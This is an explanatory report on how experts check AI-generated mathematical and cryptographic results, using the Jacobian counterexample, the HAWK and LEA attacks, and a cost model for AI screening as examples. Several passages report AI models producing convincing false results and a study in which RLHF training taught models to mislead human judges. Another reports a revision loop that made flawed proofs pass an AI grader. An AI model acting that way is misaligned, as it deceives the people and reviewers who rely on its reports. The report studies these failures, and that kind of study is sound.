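# Checking mathematical and cryptographic results produced by AI: what it costs and why

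## What counts as a result, and what has to be checked

In 2026, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to produce many research results in mathematics and cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The models have proved open conjectures, refuted others and found new attacks on ciphers. They also make many false claims that look just like results. Someone has to tell the two apart, and how long that takes depends a good deal on the kind of result.

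Two results that the AI company Anthropic published on 28 July 2026 show how wide the range is. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for signing digital messages, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Each discovery cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The HAWK attack is a program that anyone can run, and if it works a secret key comes out. The AES attack would take far too long to run, so people had to read the argument for it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found that attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. (They were not cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went, so a specialist might have been quicker.)

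### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

Most mathematicians write informal proofs, which are meant for human readers and leave out steps that the author expects them to fill in. In some fields these proofs run to scores of pages, with dozens of intermediate results that each hold only under certain conditions and must all fit together at the end. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, remarks that in his own field, analytic number theory, a single wrong minus sign in the middle can invalidate the proof of the main theorem. He also calculates that if an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. This shows why a proof with 99% of its steps right may still fail to prove its theorem, but it doesn't predict how often real proofs fail, because real errors are not independent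 and authors can repair many of them.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own strict language. Lean is currently the best known, and others include Isabelle and Rocq. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that users have to trust the kernel, the small part of the program that does the final checking. A machine-checked proof is one that a proof assistant has accepted. Somebody must first formalise it, which means translating the definitions, the theorem and the proof into the program's language. Formalisation can take people months or even years, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, though language models now do more and more of it.

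The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. That statement may differ from the theorem people have in mind. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false. For example, 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept a very short proof that this version of "Fermat's last theorem" fails.

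### Witnesses

Some claims come with a witness, an object that lets anyone confirm the claim with a short computation. For example, 7 and 13 are a witness that 91 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 91.

The most famous recent example refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space with complex coordinates to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map has an inverse, so no two points can land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an explicit map in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable 5, that has such a determinant but sends different points to the same place. A checker computes the determinant, puts the points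 into the formulas and compares the outputs. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition to AI in the subject, but grants that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand, though where it came from is much harder to see.

When a result is a small object that can be checked directly, its origin doesn't matter, and nobody has to follow or trust the model's reasoning. But many theorems say that something holds in infinitely many cases, and then there may be no such object to check, only an argument.

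### Attacks on ciphers and signatures

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits, so that only someone who holds the key can read it. With a symmetric cipher such as AES, both parties share one key. In a signature scheme, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attack is a way to do what should require the secret key without being given it, such as forging a signature. A stronger attack recovers the key itself.

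The simplest attack is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and cryptographers also measure the work in cleverer attacks as 2ⁿ operations. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work. Before July, recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, was expected to take 2⁶⁴ operations. The new attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code is expected to run for about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The same server would have needed roughly 28,000 years for 2⁶⁴ operations.

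AES-128 encrypts by repeating a scrambling step, called a round, ten times. No one has come close to breaking all ten, so researchers study reduced-round ciphers, weakened versions with fewer rounds, to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. They also tend to assume the attacker has more access than a real one probably would. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker may pick any messages, have them encrypted under the unknown key and see the output. The attack on seven-round AES needs 2¹⁰⁵ such messages. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would take more than a million years to produce that many.

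HAWK belongs to a newer family of schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Many of these schemes, including the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem is to find the shortest step between any two grid points, given only an awkward description of the grid. HAWK relies on a different problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one grid into another, given a description of each. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The evidence is that people have tried to solve them quickly and failed, so a new shortcut counts as a result even when it threatens no system in use.

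A running attack is one that a computer can carry out, so that everyone can see whether it succeeds. The test is most convincing when the sceptic picks the key. An attack on a reduced-round cipher can also be a running attack. Anthropic's researchers could check one on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovered it. A recovered key can serve as a witness even without the program, provided that somebody else made the key. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a set of workshop slides, Saarinen (2026) reports breaking five public challenges for the McEliece encryption scheme with a method that came out of AI experiments. He posted the secret keys, which pass the challenge's official test, so a doubter can check them without knowing how he got them.

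A paper attack takes too much computation to run, so the evidence for it is a written argument that it would work and an estimate of the computation required. The argument often relies on heuristic assumptions, which nobody has proved but which specialists expect to hold in practice. They do not always hold. In June 2026 four human cryptographers proposed a fast attack on HAWK that relied on four such assumptions. When Saarinen built much of it with AI help, his experiments suggested that the fourth fails. An attack can also run against one version of a scheme and remain a paper attack on others. Anthropic's code recovers keys for HAWK-256, but the larger versions remain out of reach, so the attack's implications for them have to be argued on paper.

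### Result slop

"Result slop" is this report's name for claimed results from language models that look plausible, are false or empty, and take expert time to reject. It is not an established term. In *What is AI slop?*, Furze (2026) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of slop as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity by AI. Furze prefers a definition that was circulating online, that slop takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) also lists this imbalance of effort as a mark of slop, along with surface competence that has little substance beneath it.

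The closest term to "empty" is "science slop", which the essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* uses for work that has the form of scholarship and seems technically competent but adds no understanding. Its example is a physics paper with correct mathematics that yields criteria unconnected to the problem the paper set out to solve. "Empty" is meant to cover results like these.

A bogus 20-page proof meets the requirement that rejection take expert time. A system can write one in minutes and an expert may need days to verify it, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on one such system. A bogus counterexample hardly qualifies, because computation exposes it in a minute.

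AI authorship is not in itself a flaw. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents measures of how coherent a paper's reasoning is, which could pick out the AI-generated paper from a matched pair 85.9% of the time. These measures are useful for identifying who wrote a paper, but much less useful for checking whether its theorem is true. One contributor to the forum thread *Ethereum Cryptography and AI slop* complains that people treat "written by AI" and "has no security analysis" as a single warning sign. Filtering on authorship rejects careful work by people who had a model's help, while still accepting human-written schemes that nobody has analysed.

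False results from AI are hard to spot. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, observed that however good models are at producing real results, they are much better at producing misleading results that look real. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) offers a reason: generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, not for the property its appearance should indicate. Referees have long taken clumsy exposition or a neglected special case as a sign that an author is out of their depth. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, notes that models rarely make such visible mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a basic flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. The security researcher Olejnik describes the same problem as an author in *AI grinding*. He found it easy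 to get ideas for attacks with AI, but hard to get rid of the bad ones.

All of this is testimony from people who work with the models, and no count supports Green's "much better". His remark is also about the models of last July, which have since improved. Later figures don't settle the matter. Liu reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified, and within days withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Seventeen out of 722 is a small share, but other errors may remain in the manuscripts nobody has checked.

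Green also separated results by how people confirm them. If an attack runs in a few hours, others can confirm it by running the code. For a speedup like the one for seven-round AES, a machine-checked proof can help, but its value depends heavily on how the theorem is stated, which experts often have to judge. He noticed that many of the year's exciting mathematical results came with either a machine-checkable proof of a well-understood theorem or a simple counterexample, and that groups of experts had spent a long time on the others. This may partly be a selection effect, since a result that nobody can confirm is unlikely to become famous.

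### Four questions

Checking whether a result is "right" requires asking four separate questions: whether the argument is correct, whether it shows what its author claims, whether the result is new, and whether it matters.

A proof can be correct without establishing the result people attribute to it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Lean can check the proof, so nobody needs to read every line, but a person still has to read the statement. A similar problem arises in cryptography, where a recent paper on McEliece gives a way to tell the scheme's public keys from random data. This does not by itself decrypt anything, but Saarinen complains that everyone is already acting as if it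 broke the scheme.

A proof can be correct without being new, so someone also has to search the literature for earlier solutions. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, Problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A checker can search the literature before checking the proof, and that would have been the better order here.

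People in the field should judge whether a result matters, and they may disagree with the headlines. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which according to Liu remains wide open. Of Anthropic's two attacks, the one on AES took a month to check, but Green thought it was a small increment. The attack on HAWK was more important, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme from the US government's standards competition the day after the announcement.

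The table below covers whether each result is correct and what it shows. Novelty and importance need human judgement in every row. An AI reviewer is a language model that looks for errors in a proof or paper.

| Kind of result | Who or what can check that it is correct | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or other witness | Anyone, by a short computation | Whether it answers the question people were asking |
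| Running attack | Anyone with the code and enough computer time, on a key of their own choosing | Whether it extends to full-size keys or to all the rounds |
| Paper attack | Specialists who read the argument, helped by experiments on parts of it | Whether the heuristic assumptions and the cost estimate hold |
| Informal proof | Specialists who read it, perhaps with help from AI reviewers | Whether the theorem as proved is the one announced |
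| Machine-checked proof | The kernel of the proof assistant | Whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem |

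## Theory: when checking is easier than finding, and when it is not

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check efficiently. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The solution being checked is called a certificate, or witness. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that a computer can check efficiently but cannot find efficiently.

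Wigderson's *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009) applies the idea to mathematics. Mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove Fermat's last theorem, but once Andrew Wiles wrote his 200-page proof, others could check it in a couple of years. Wigderson adds that if Wiles had written every step in a formal language, the proof might have run to 20,000 pages, but a simple program could have checked it in one second.

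Only the 20,000-page version would be a certificate in the sense of NP. Madhu Sudan's review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes a system of logic as a fast procedure that takes an assertion and some evidence and outputs "accept" or "reject". An assertion is a theorem if the procedure accepts some evidence for it. This presupposes that the assertion is exact and the evidence is complete, with nothing left to interpretation. A proof in Lean meets these conditions, but an ordinary mathematics paper does not.

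### What an informal proof leaves to the reader

To check a step of an informal proof, a reader has to work out what the author left out. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has the checker write a more detailed derivation of each step that follows the same route to the same conclusion. Failing to produce one is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove the step wrong, because the checker may have missed the reason it is right. Checking a proof therefore involves many small searches for proofs, which is the kind of work that was supposed to be harder than checking.

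Most of these searches are easy. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives the example of a solution that goes straight from a + √b = 2 + √22, where a and b are whole numbers, to a = 2 and b = 22. Readers accept this at once, but a formal proof needs an argument. If a were not 2, then √b would equal (2 − a) + √22, and squaring both sides would imply that √22 is a fraction, but it is irrational.

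In a research paper such steps add up. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) compares two versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets with additive structure. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and 17 numbered results, such as theorems and lemmas. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Even if we also count the informal proof's 67 numbered formulas and 15 to 20 definitions, the Lean version has roughly nine times as many pieces. Some of the difference comes from how people write Lean, but much of it is detail that a reader of the informal proof has to supply.

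Specialists can quickly fill in the steps a proof leaves out because they have seen similar ones before. Wigderson thinks that competent mathematicians can check most known proofs within days. Readers from outside the field take longer. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

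For single steps, checking is easier than finding, as is usually believed. The three models tested in *Hard2Verify* (2025) were generally better at judging the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right. But a checker that judges most steps correctly can still miss the one error that invalidates the proof.

### Spot checks

Even a long proof can be checked quickly if it is written in the right form. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed that anyone who has a formal proof can efficiently rewrite it so that a few random spot checks are enough. Computer scientists call the rewritten proof a probabilistically checkable proof.

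Spot checks don't work on an ordinary proof. If one step in a million is false, a checker who reads ten steps at random will almost certainly miss it. A holographic proof spreads the effect of any error across the whole text by encoding the proof as values of low-degree polynomials. Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, so they almost always differ at a point chosen at random. The same is largely true of other low-degree polynomials. According to *Holographic proof* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, one round of checks misses a serious error at most half the time, so 20 independent rounds miss it less than once in a million.

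This encoding doesn't help with an informal proof, because it starts from a formal one. The claim must also be formal and self-contained. The encyclopedia's example is the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a simple closed curve divides the plane into two parts. That takes one line in English, but a formal statement is book-length because it must also define a curve and the analysis, topology, set theory and logic behind that definition. The claim also has to be in an error-correcting code. Otherwise someone could announce a remarkable theorem and attach a correct proof of a slightly different, useless one, and a checker who reads only a few symbols wouldn't notice.

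In research mathematics, a proof has to be formalised before it can be spot-checked, and formalising it takes the most work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes that the libraries of formal definitions needed for this are still far from complete. Once an author has formalised a proof, an ordinary kernel can check it. Spot checks are most valuable for computations so large that even a machine would struggle to repeat them.

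### Refuting a proof and refuting a claim

If someone claims that 91 = 7 × 11, a quick multiplication shows that the factorization is wrong, but 91 still isn't prime, because it equals 7 × 13. In the same way, an error in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a faulty proof of a true theorem, that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply all the whole numbers up to N, add one, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, and it is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The mistake is inferring that M is prime. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A short repair is to say instead that M must have a prime factor, which must be larger than N.

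Some errors are much harder to repair. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. The theorem is true, but the proof that eventually succeeded relied on a computer.

Refuting the claim itself requires a counterexample or a proof of the opposite, and sometimes neither is available. Suppose a model's output includes a supposedly fast algorithm for one of the lattice problems behind the new cryptographic standards, and an argument that it works. No known theorem rules such an algorithm out, so a sceptic has to find the mistake in the argument. Even then, some other fast algorithm may exist.

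A mistake in a proof can be hard to find even for people who know there is one. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. At least one proof had to be wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find an error in the other's, but neither could. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group produced another proof that supported it.

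Checking a proof gets easier once someone has pointed to a suspect line. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the same language model on two tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at telling right solutions from wrong ones and 0.90 at telling whether a particular proposed error was real and serious. So a reader who rejects a proof can save others much of the work by saying exactly where it fails.

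The author may then try to fill the gap, and human authors often succeed. In Buzzard's forum thread *Discussion* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl explains that there is more evidence for a human proof than the paper shows, because authors leave out much of what they worked out. She wants a deliberately higher standard for machine-generated text. Judging how serious a gap is also takes skill. An AI grader described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) sometimes treated a false general claim as merely unjustified, and gave partial credit to an invalid proof.

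A model can revise a flawed proof in minutes, but the reader then has to check it again. Repeated revisions can also make the remaining errors harder to see. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model wrote proofs, another graded them, and the writer revised in response to the grader's comments. The grader sometimes ended up accepting a deeply flawed proof almost completely. The paper's hypothesis is that the revisions caused this by making the proof look right to that particular grader.

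Human readers can be misled as well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied a common kind of training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. People judging the model's answers to questions were wrong 42.9% of the time before this training and 58.5% after it. When they judged its computer programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the people were not refereeing proofs. The model also misled people far less often when the researchers trained it with a better measure of success. But any training that rewards a model for convincing people also rewards errors that they don't notice.

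### The cost of a confirmed result

The time needed to confirm a result also depends on how many of the claims are true. Suppose a share p of them is true, and an expert needs c hours to check each one and always reaches the right verdict. Checking n claims takes nc hours and confirms np results, so each confirmed result takes c/p hours on average. If 5% of claims are true and a check takes 20 hours, the expert works 400 hours, or ten full-time weeks, for each confirmed result, and spends 380 of those hours on false claims.

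Now suppose that an AI reviewer, which costs almost nothing to run, screens the claims first. It passes a share s of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. Of n claims, nps true ones and n(1 − p)f false ones reach the expert, who spends c hours on each. Dividing the total hours by the nps confirmed results gives the cost of each:

c(ps + (1 − p)f) / (ps)

Suppose the screen passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are true and 45 of those pass, along with 95 of the 950 false claims. The expert spends 2,800 hours reading these 140 claims and confirms 45 results, or about 62 hours per confirmed result. This is much less time than the expert would need without the screen, but only about a third of the claims the expert reads are true. The screen also rejects five true claims, and nobody knows which ones they are.

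These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for mathematics as a whole. Nie and colleagues derive an equivalent formula that counts reviews instead of hours. They also warn against judging a screen by its overall accuracy. In this example, a screen that rejected everything would judge 95% of the claims correctly but never find a result.

The next table shows what happens to the 62 hours when one input changes and the others stay the same.

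| Input | Starting value | Hours per confirmed result if halved | Hours per confirmed result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per check (c) | 20 | 31 | 124 |
| Share of claims that are true (p) | 5% | 107 | 40 |
| Share of false claims that pass (f) | 10% | 41 | 104 |
| Share of true claims that pass (s) | 90% | 104 | 58 (at the maximum, 100%) |

For the same proportional change, the hours per check affect the total most, because the total is proportional to them. But f matters most to someone designing a screen. Cutting it from 10% to 1% reduces the total to 24 hours, whereas passing every true claim would save only four hours. The value of s matters because it determines how many true results are lost. Nie and colleagues therefore limit that loss first, then try to reject as many false claims as they can.

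A screen that passes only 10% of false claims may be optimistic for research mathematics. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, and on research-level problems their untrained screen let through about 40% of the wrong proofs when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the right ones. At those rates, a confirmed result would take about 180 hours. The screen also becomes less effective if authors can use it themselves. If a model rewrites each claim until it passes, up to ten times, and each attempt at a false claim has an independent 10% chance of passing, then 65% of false claims get through and a confirmed result takes nearly 270 hours.

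The share of true claims could change more than anything else. If people submitted many more bad claims and the share fell from 5% to 0.5%, a confirmed result would take about 460 hours even with the original screen, which is more than it took with no screen when 5% were true. The screen would have to pass only about 1% of false claims to bring the time back to 62 hours.

Another assumption in the model is that false claims take as long to check as true ones. Some false claims contain a blunder that an expert sees in ten minutes, but others take weeks to check. With the original screen, the expert reads about two false claims for every result confirmed, so each extra hour spent on an average false claim adds about two hours of checking time per confirmed result.

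### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that mathematicians settle claims collectively, not through a single expert as in the discussion so far. They described a proof as a message. A mathematician first tries it on colleagues, then circulates a draft, then sends it to referees, and at each stage a proof that nobody finds convincing or interesting tends to drop out. Readers who believe a published theorem restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. If it never leads to a contradiction, their confidence in it grows. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanisław Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most were ignored. When errors were found, other mathematicians corrected them, rather than formal logic.

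The paper mainly argued against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software does what it should. De Millo and colleagues thought such proofs were too long and dull for anyone to read, and so could never earn trust the way a theorem does. They also predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never approve a real program of any size.

The paper drew strong criticism. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who responded that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits it with excellent observations but thinks it reached wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, it contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts defended. The paper was still drawing objections forty years later. Lipton (2019) reports that an editor wanted to include it in a collection of classic papers, but a colleague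 of the editor's called it *a polemical overreach*, which Lipton used as his title.

The critics were right about machines. Hardware designers now use formal verification widely, and Lean has accepted proofs that nobody would read line by line, such as the 230,000 lines on fluid flow. But the paper is still right that somebody has to judge informally whether a program does what people want, because what they want is informal and the program is formal. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to formal statements of theorems.

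They also explain why the social process comes under strain when claims are easy to produce. When only people could produce proofs, the same community wrote and read them, so the number of claims and the capacity to check them grew together. Now the number of claims depends on how much someone will spend on computing, while the number of checks is still the available expert hours divided by the hours per check. At 20 hours each, checking the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take about 14,000 hours, or roughly seven years of one person's working time.

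Kallel and El Louadi assume that the supply of expert time will stay fixed for some years and that nothing will greatly reduce the expert time each check takes. The second assumption is more doubtful, because AI reviewers may take over much of the reading. Experts can also still work quickly when a result interests them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day OpenAI announced the result, five mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves.

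Few claims get that kind of attention. Mathematicians already dealt with a surplus of theorems by ignoring most of them, and they can ignore more. In the model, ignoring results is a screen that takes no effort but rejects a great many true results along with the false ones. De Millo and colleagues thought readers pick out what is simple and attractive, but a language model can make a false proof look simple and attractive too.

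People who use a false theorem may still discover the error later, when they reach a contradiction, but this is slow, and others may build on the error in the meantime. Liu describes the same problem in systems of AI agents that prove theorems together. If the verifier is weak, false lemmas accumulate in the agents' shared store of facts and ruin the whole run.

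## Results that carry their own check: counterexamples and attacks that run

Several of the most important AI results of 2026 are counterexamples or attack programs that run. A false counterexample or a broken attack program fails the first time anybody tests it, whereas a false lemma can go unnoticed for years.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant must have a polynomial inverse, another polynomial map that takes every point back to where it started.

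The converse is easy to prove. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, the Jacobian determinants of the two maps multiply to 1 at every point. The first map's determinant is therefore a polynomial that is never zero, and over the complex numbers such a polynomial must be constant.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) recalls an old theorem that a polynomial map from complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two points to the same place. This makes the conjecture unusually easy to refute once someone has the right map. Every counterexample must send two points to the same place, and a checker needs to see those two points.

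The map that Alpöge posted, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reprints, sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check that two points have the same image, put them into the formulas:

| | First point: (0, 0, −1/4) | Second point: (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|
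| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 |
| a | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| b | 0 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The third point is the second with the signs of x and y reversed. This reversal leaves a unchanged and reverses the signs of b and c, which are both zero here.

The other half of the check is the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix of rates at which a, b and c change when x, y or z changes alone. At the point (1, −1, 0), for example, the rows are (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (8, −3, −1). The last column has only one nonzero entry, so the determinant is −1 × (−1 × 4 − 1 × (−6)) = −2.

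The determinant has to be −2 at each of infinitely many points. Since it is a polynomial, this can be checked by expanding it and seeing that every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. The expansion is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it at once. Someone without such a program could calculate the determinant at a random point instead. The determinant has degree at most 14, so if it were not always −2, the chance of getting −2 at a point whose coordinates are random whole numbers between 1 and a million would be at most 14 in a million.

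According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, several mathematicians have verified the result independently. People also posted Lean versions on the day of the announcement, and Ramos and colleagues quickly checked the map in Isabelle, using AI to help write the proof. A proof assistant adds little certainty to such a short calculation. It was more useful for proving consequences, such as Ramos and colleagues' result that adding coordinates the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The calculation has no bearing on dimension two.

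### The attack on HAWK

HAWK hides an ordinary square grid, with 512 dimensions in HAWK-256 and 1,024 or 2,048 in the versions meant for use. The secret key is effectively the grid's axes. The public key describes the same grid using a skewed set of steps, giving their lengths and the angles between them, and it is hard to find the axes from this description. Anyone who finds a suitable set of axes can forge signatures.

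A square grid has many symmetries, such as swapping two axes or flipping one, that map the grid onto itself. An attacker who can't see the axes can carry out only the few that HAWK's structure reveals. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) showed that an attacker who knew one more symmetry could work with a grid of at most half the dimension, but nobody knew how to get one from HAWK's public key.

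Claude Mythos Preview found a way, which Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe. (SVP is the problem of finding a grid's shortest step.) Each entry in a HAWK key is a list of coefficients, and there is a simple operation that reverses the sign of every second one. The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine applying this operation to the secret key and "dividing" the result by the original key. The quotient, V, would provide the missing symmetry.
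2. The attacker can't compute V directly, because that takes the secret key. But V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The solutions form a new grid with half the dimension of the original, and V is one of its shortest steps.
3. The attacker searches the new grid for its shortest steps and uses a simple test to pick out V from among them.
4. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a working key.

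The third step takes most of the computation, but it is much easier than the search that earlier attacks needed. The table compares the two, and its "before" dimensions are the ones HAWK's designers used to set its security level.

| Version | Dimension of the hardest search, before and after | Estimated cost, before and after | Has anyone run the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, now 129 | 2⁶⁴, now 2³⁸ operations | Yes |
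| HAWK-512 | 452, now 257 | 2¹⁵⁰, now 2¹⁰⁸ gates | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, now 513 | 2²⁸⁸, now 2¹⁸² gates | No |

Finding, developing and testing the attack took about 60 hours. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, one of the AI agents at first rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Because the attack could be run as a program, the person in charge didn't have to judge which agent had the better argument.

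A sceptic can test the released code by generating a new HAWK-256 key pair, giving the program only the public key and waiting a few hours. The program finds a private key that is equivalent to the original but not identical, so the test is whether the recovered key can sign. According to The Hacker News, the code signs a message with it and checks the signature with the reference software of NIST, the US standards agency that was considering HAWK.

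Anthropic posted the attack on NIST's public forum on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result had been independently confirmed, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the post. But the designers had received the attack in June, so they had weeks to study it. They confirmed that it roughly halves the size of the search. Doubling the parameters would have restored HAWK's security but made it uncompetitive.

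### From the small version to the full-size keys

The designers published HAWK-256 as a target for attackers. The versions meant for real use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. No run can confirm the figures for these two, because a million machines each performing 10¹⁵ gate operations a second would need about 10,000 years to perform 2¹⁰⁸ operations.

The claim about full-size keys therefore has two parts that need different checks. The first is a theorem that recovering a key reduces to searches in a certain dimension, and people have to check it by reading the proof. The second is a model of how much computation those searches take. The run on HAWK-256 is good evidence that the steps of the attack work together, but much weaker evidence for the amount of computation needed at larger sizes.

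The units in the table also differ. If 2³⁸ operations take 96 processor cores three hours and 42 minutes, each core does about 215,000 operations a second. A modern core carries out billions of instructions a second, so each operation must take thousands of instructions, which is far more work than a single gate in the other two rows.

Tests on small versions can be misleading about large ones. In the attack on HAWK that human cryptographers proposed in June, each attempt succeeds only with some probability. Saarinen tested toy versions and found that a number that governs how rarely attempts succeed rose from about 242 to 87,330 when he doubled the size from 8 to 16. The attack needed this number to grow much more slowly. Claude's attack doesn't rely on a similar assumption for the dimension of its search, which Straznickas and Weis prove.

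Other work makes the weakness at full size more credible. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, submitted an attack by a different route two days after Anthropic's announcement. For HAWK-256, their attack needs searches in dimension 193, which is worse than Claude's 129 but better than an earlier method's 257. Qtonic Quantum also mentions a weaker attack that another researcher had produced with GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas, quoted in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. None of this confirms the exact exponents, but the designers did not need them to decide.

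### LEA and the test with random keys

Anthropic's researchers could also test Claude Mythos Preview's attack on 13-round LEA by using it to recover random keys. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ work. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

The researchers recovered keys before they understood the attack well. When they announced it, they still didn't know exactly how many messages it needs, why some keys are harder to recover than others, or how it extends to 14 rounds. By contrast, they had to understand the attack on seven-round AES before they could trust it.

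A single recovered key is strong evidence that a program works, since nobody guesses a random 128-bit key by luck. A tester has to try many keys to estimate what fraction the attack can recover, because one success is weak evidence of that. If a fifth of all keys resisted the attack, the chance of recovering 20 randomly chosen keys in a row would be only about 1%.

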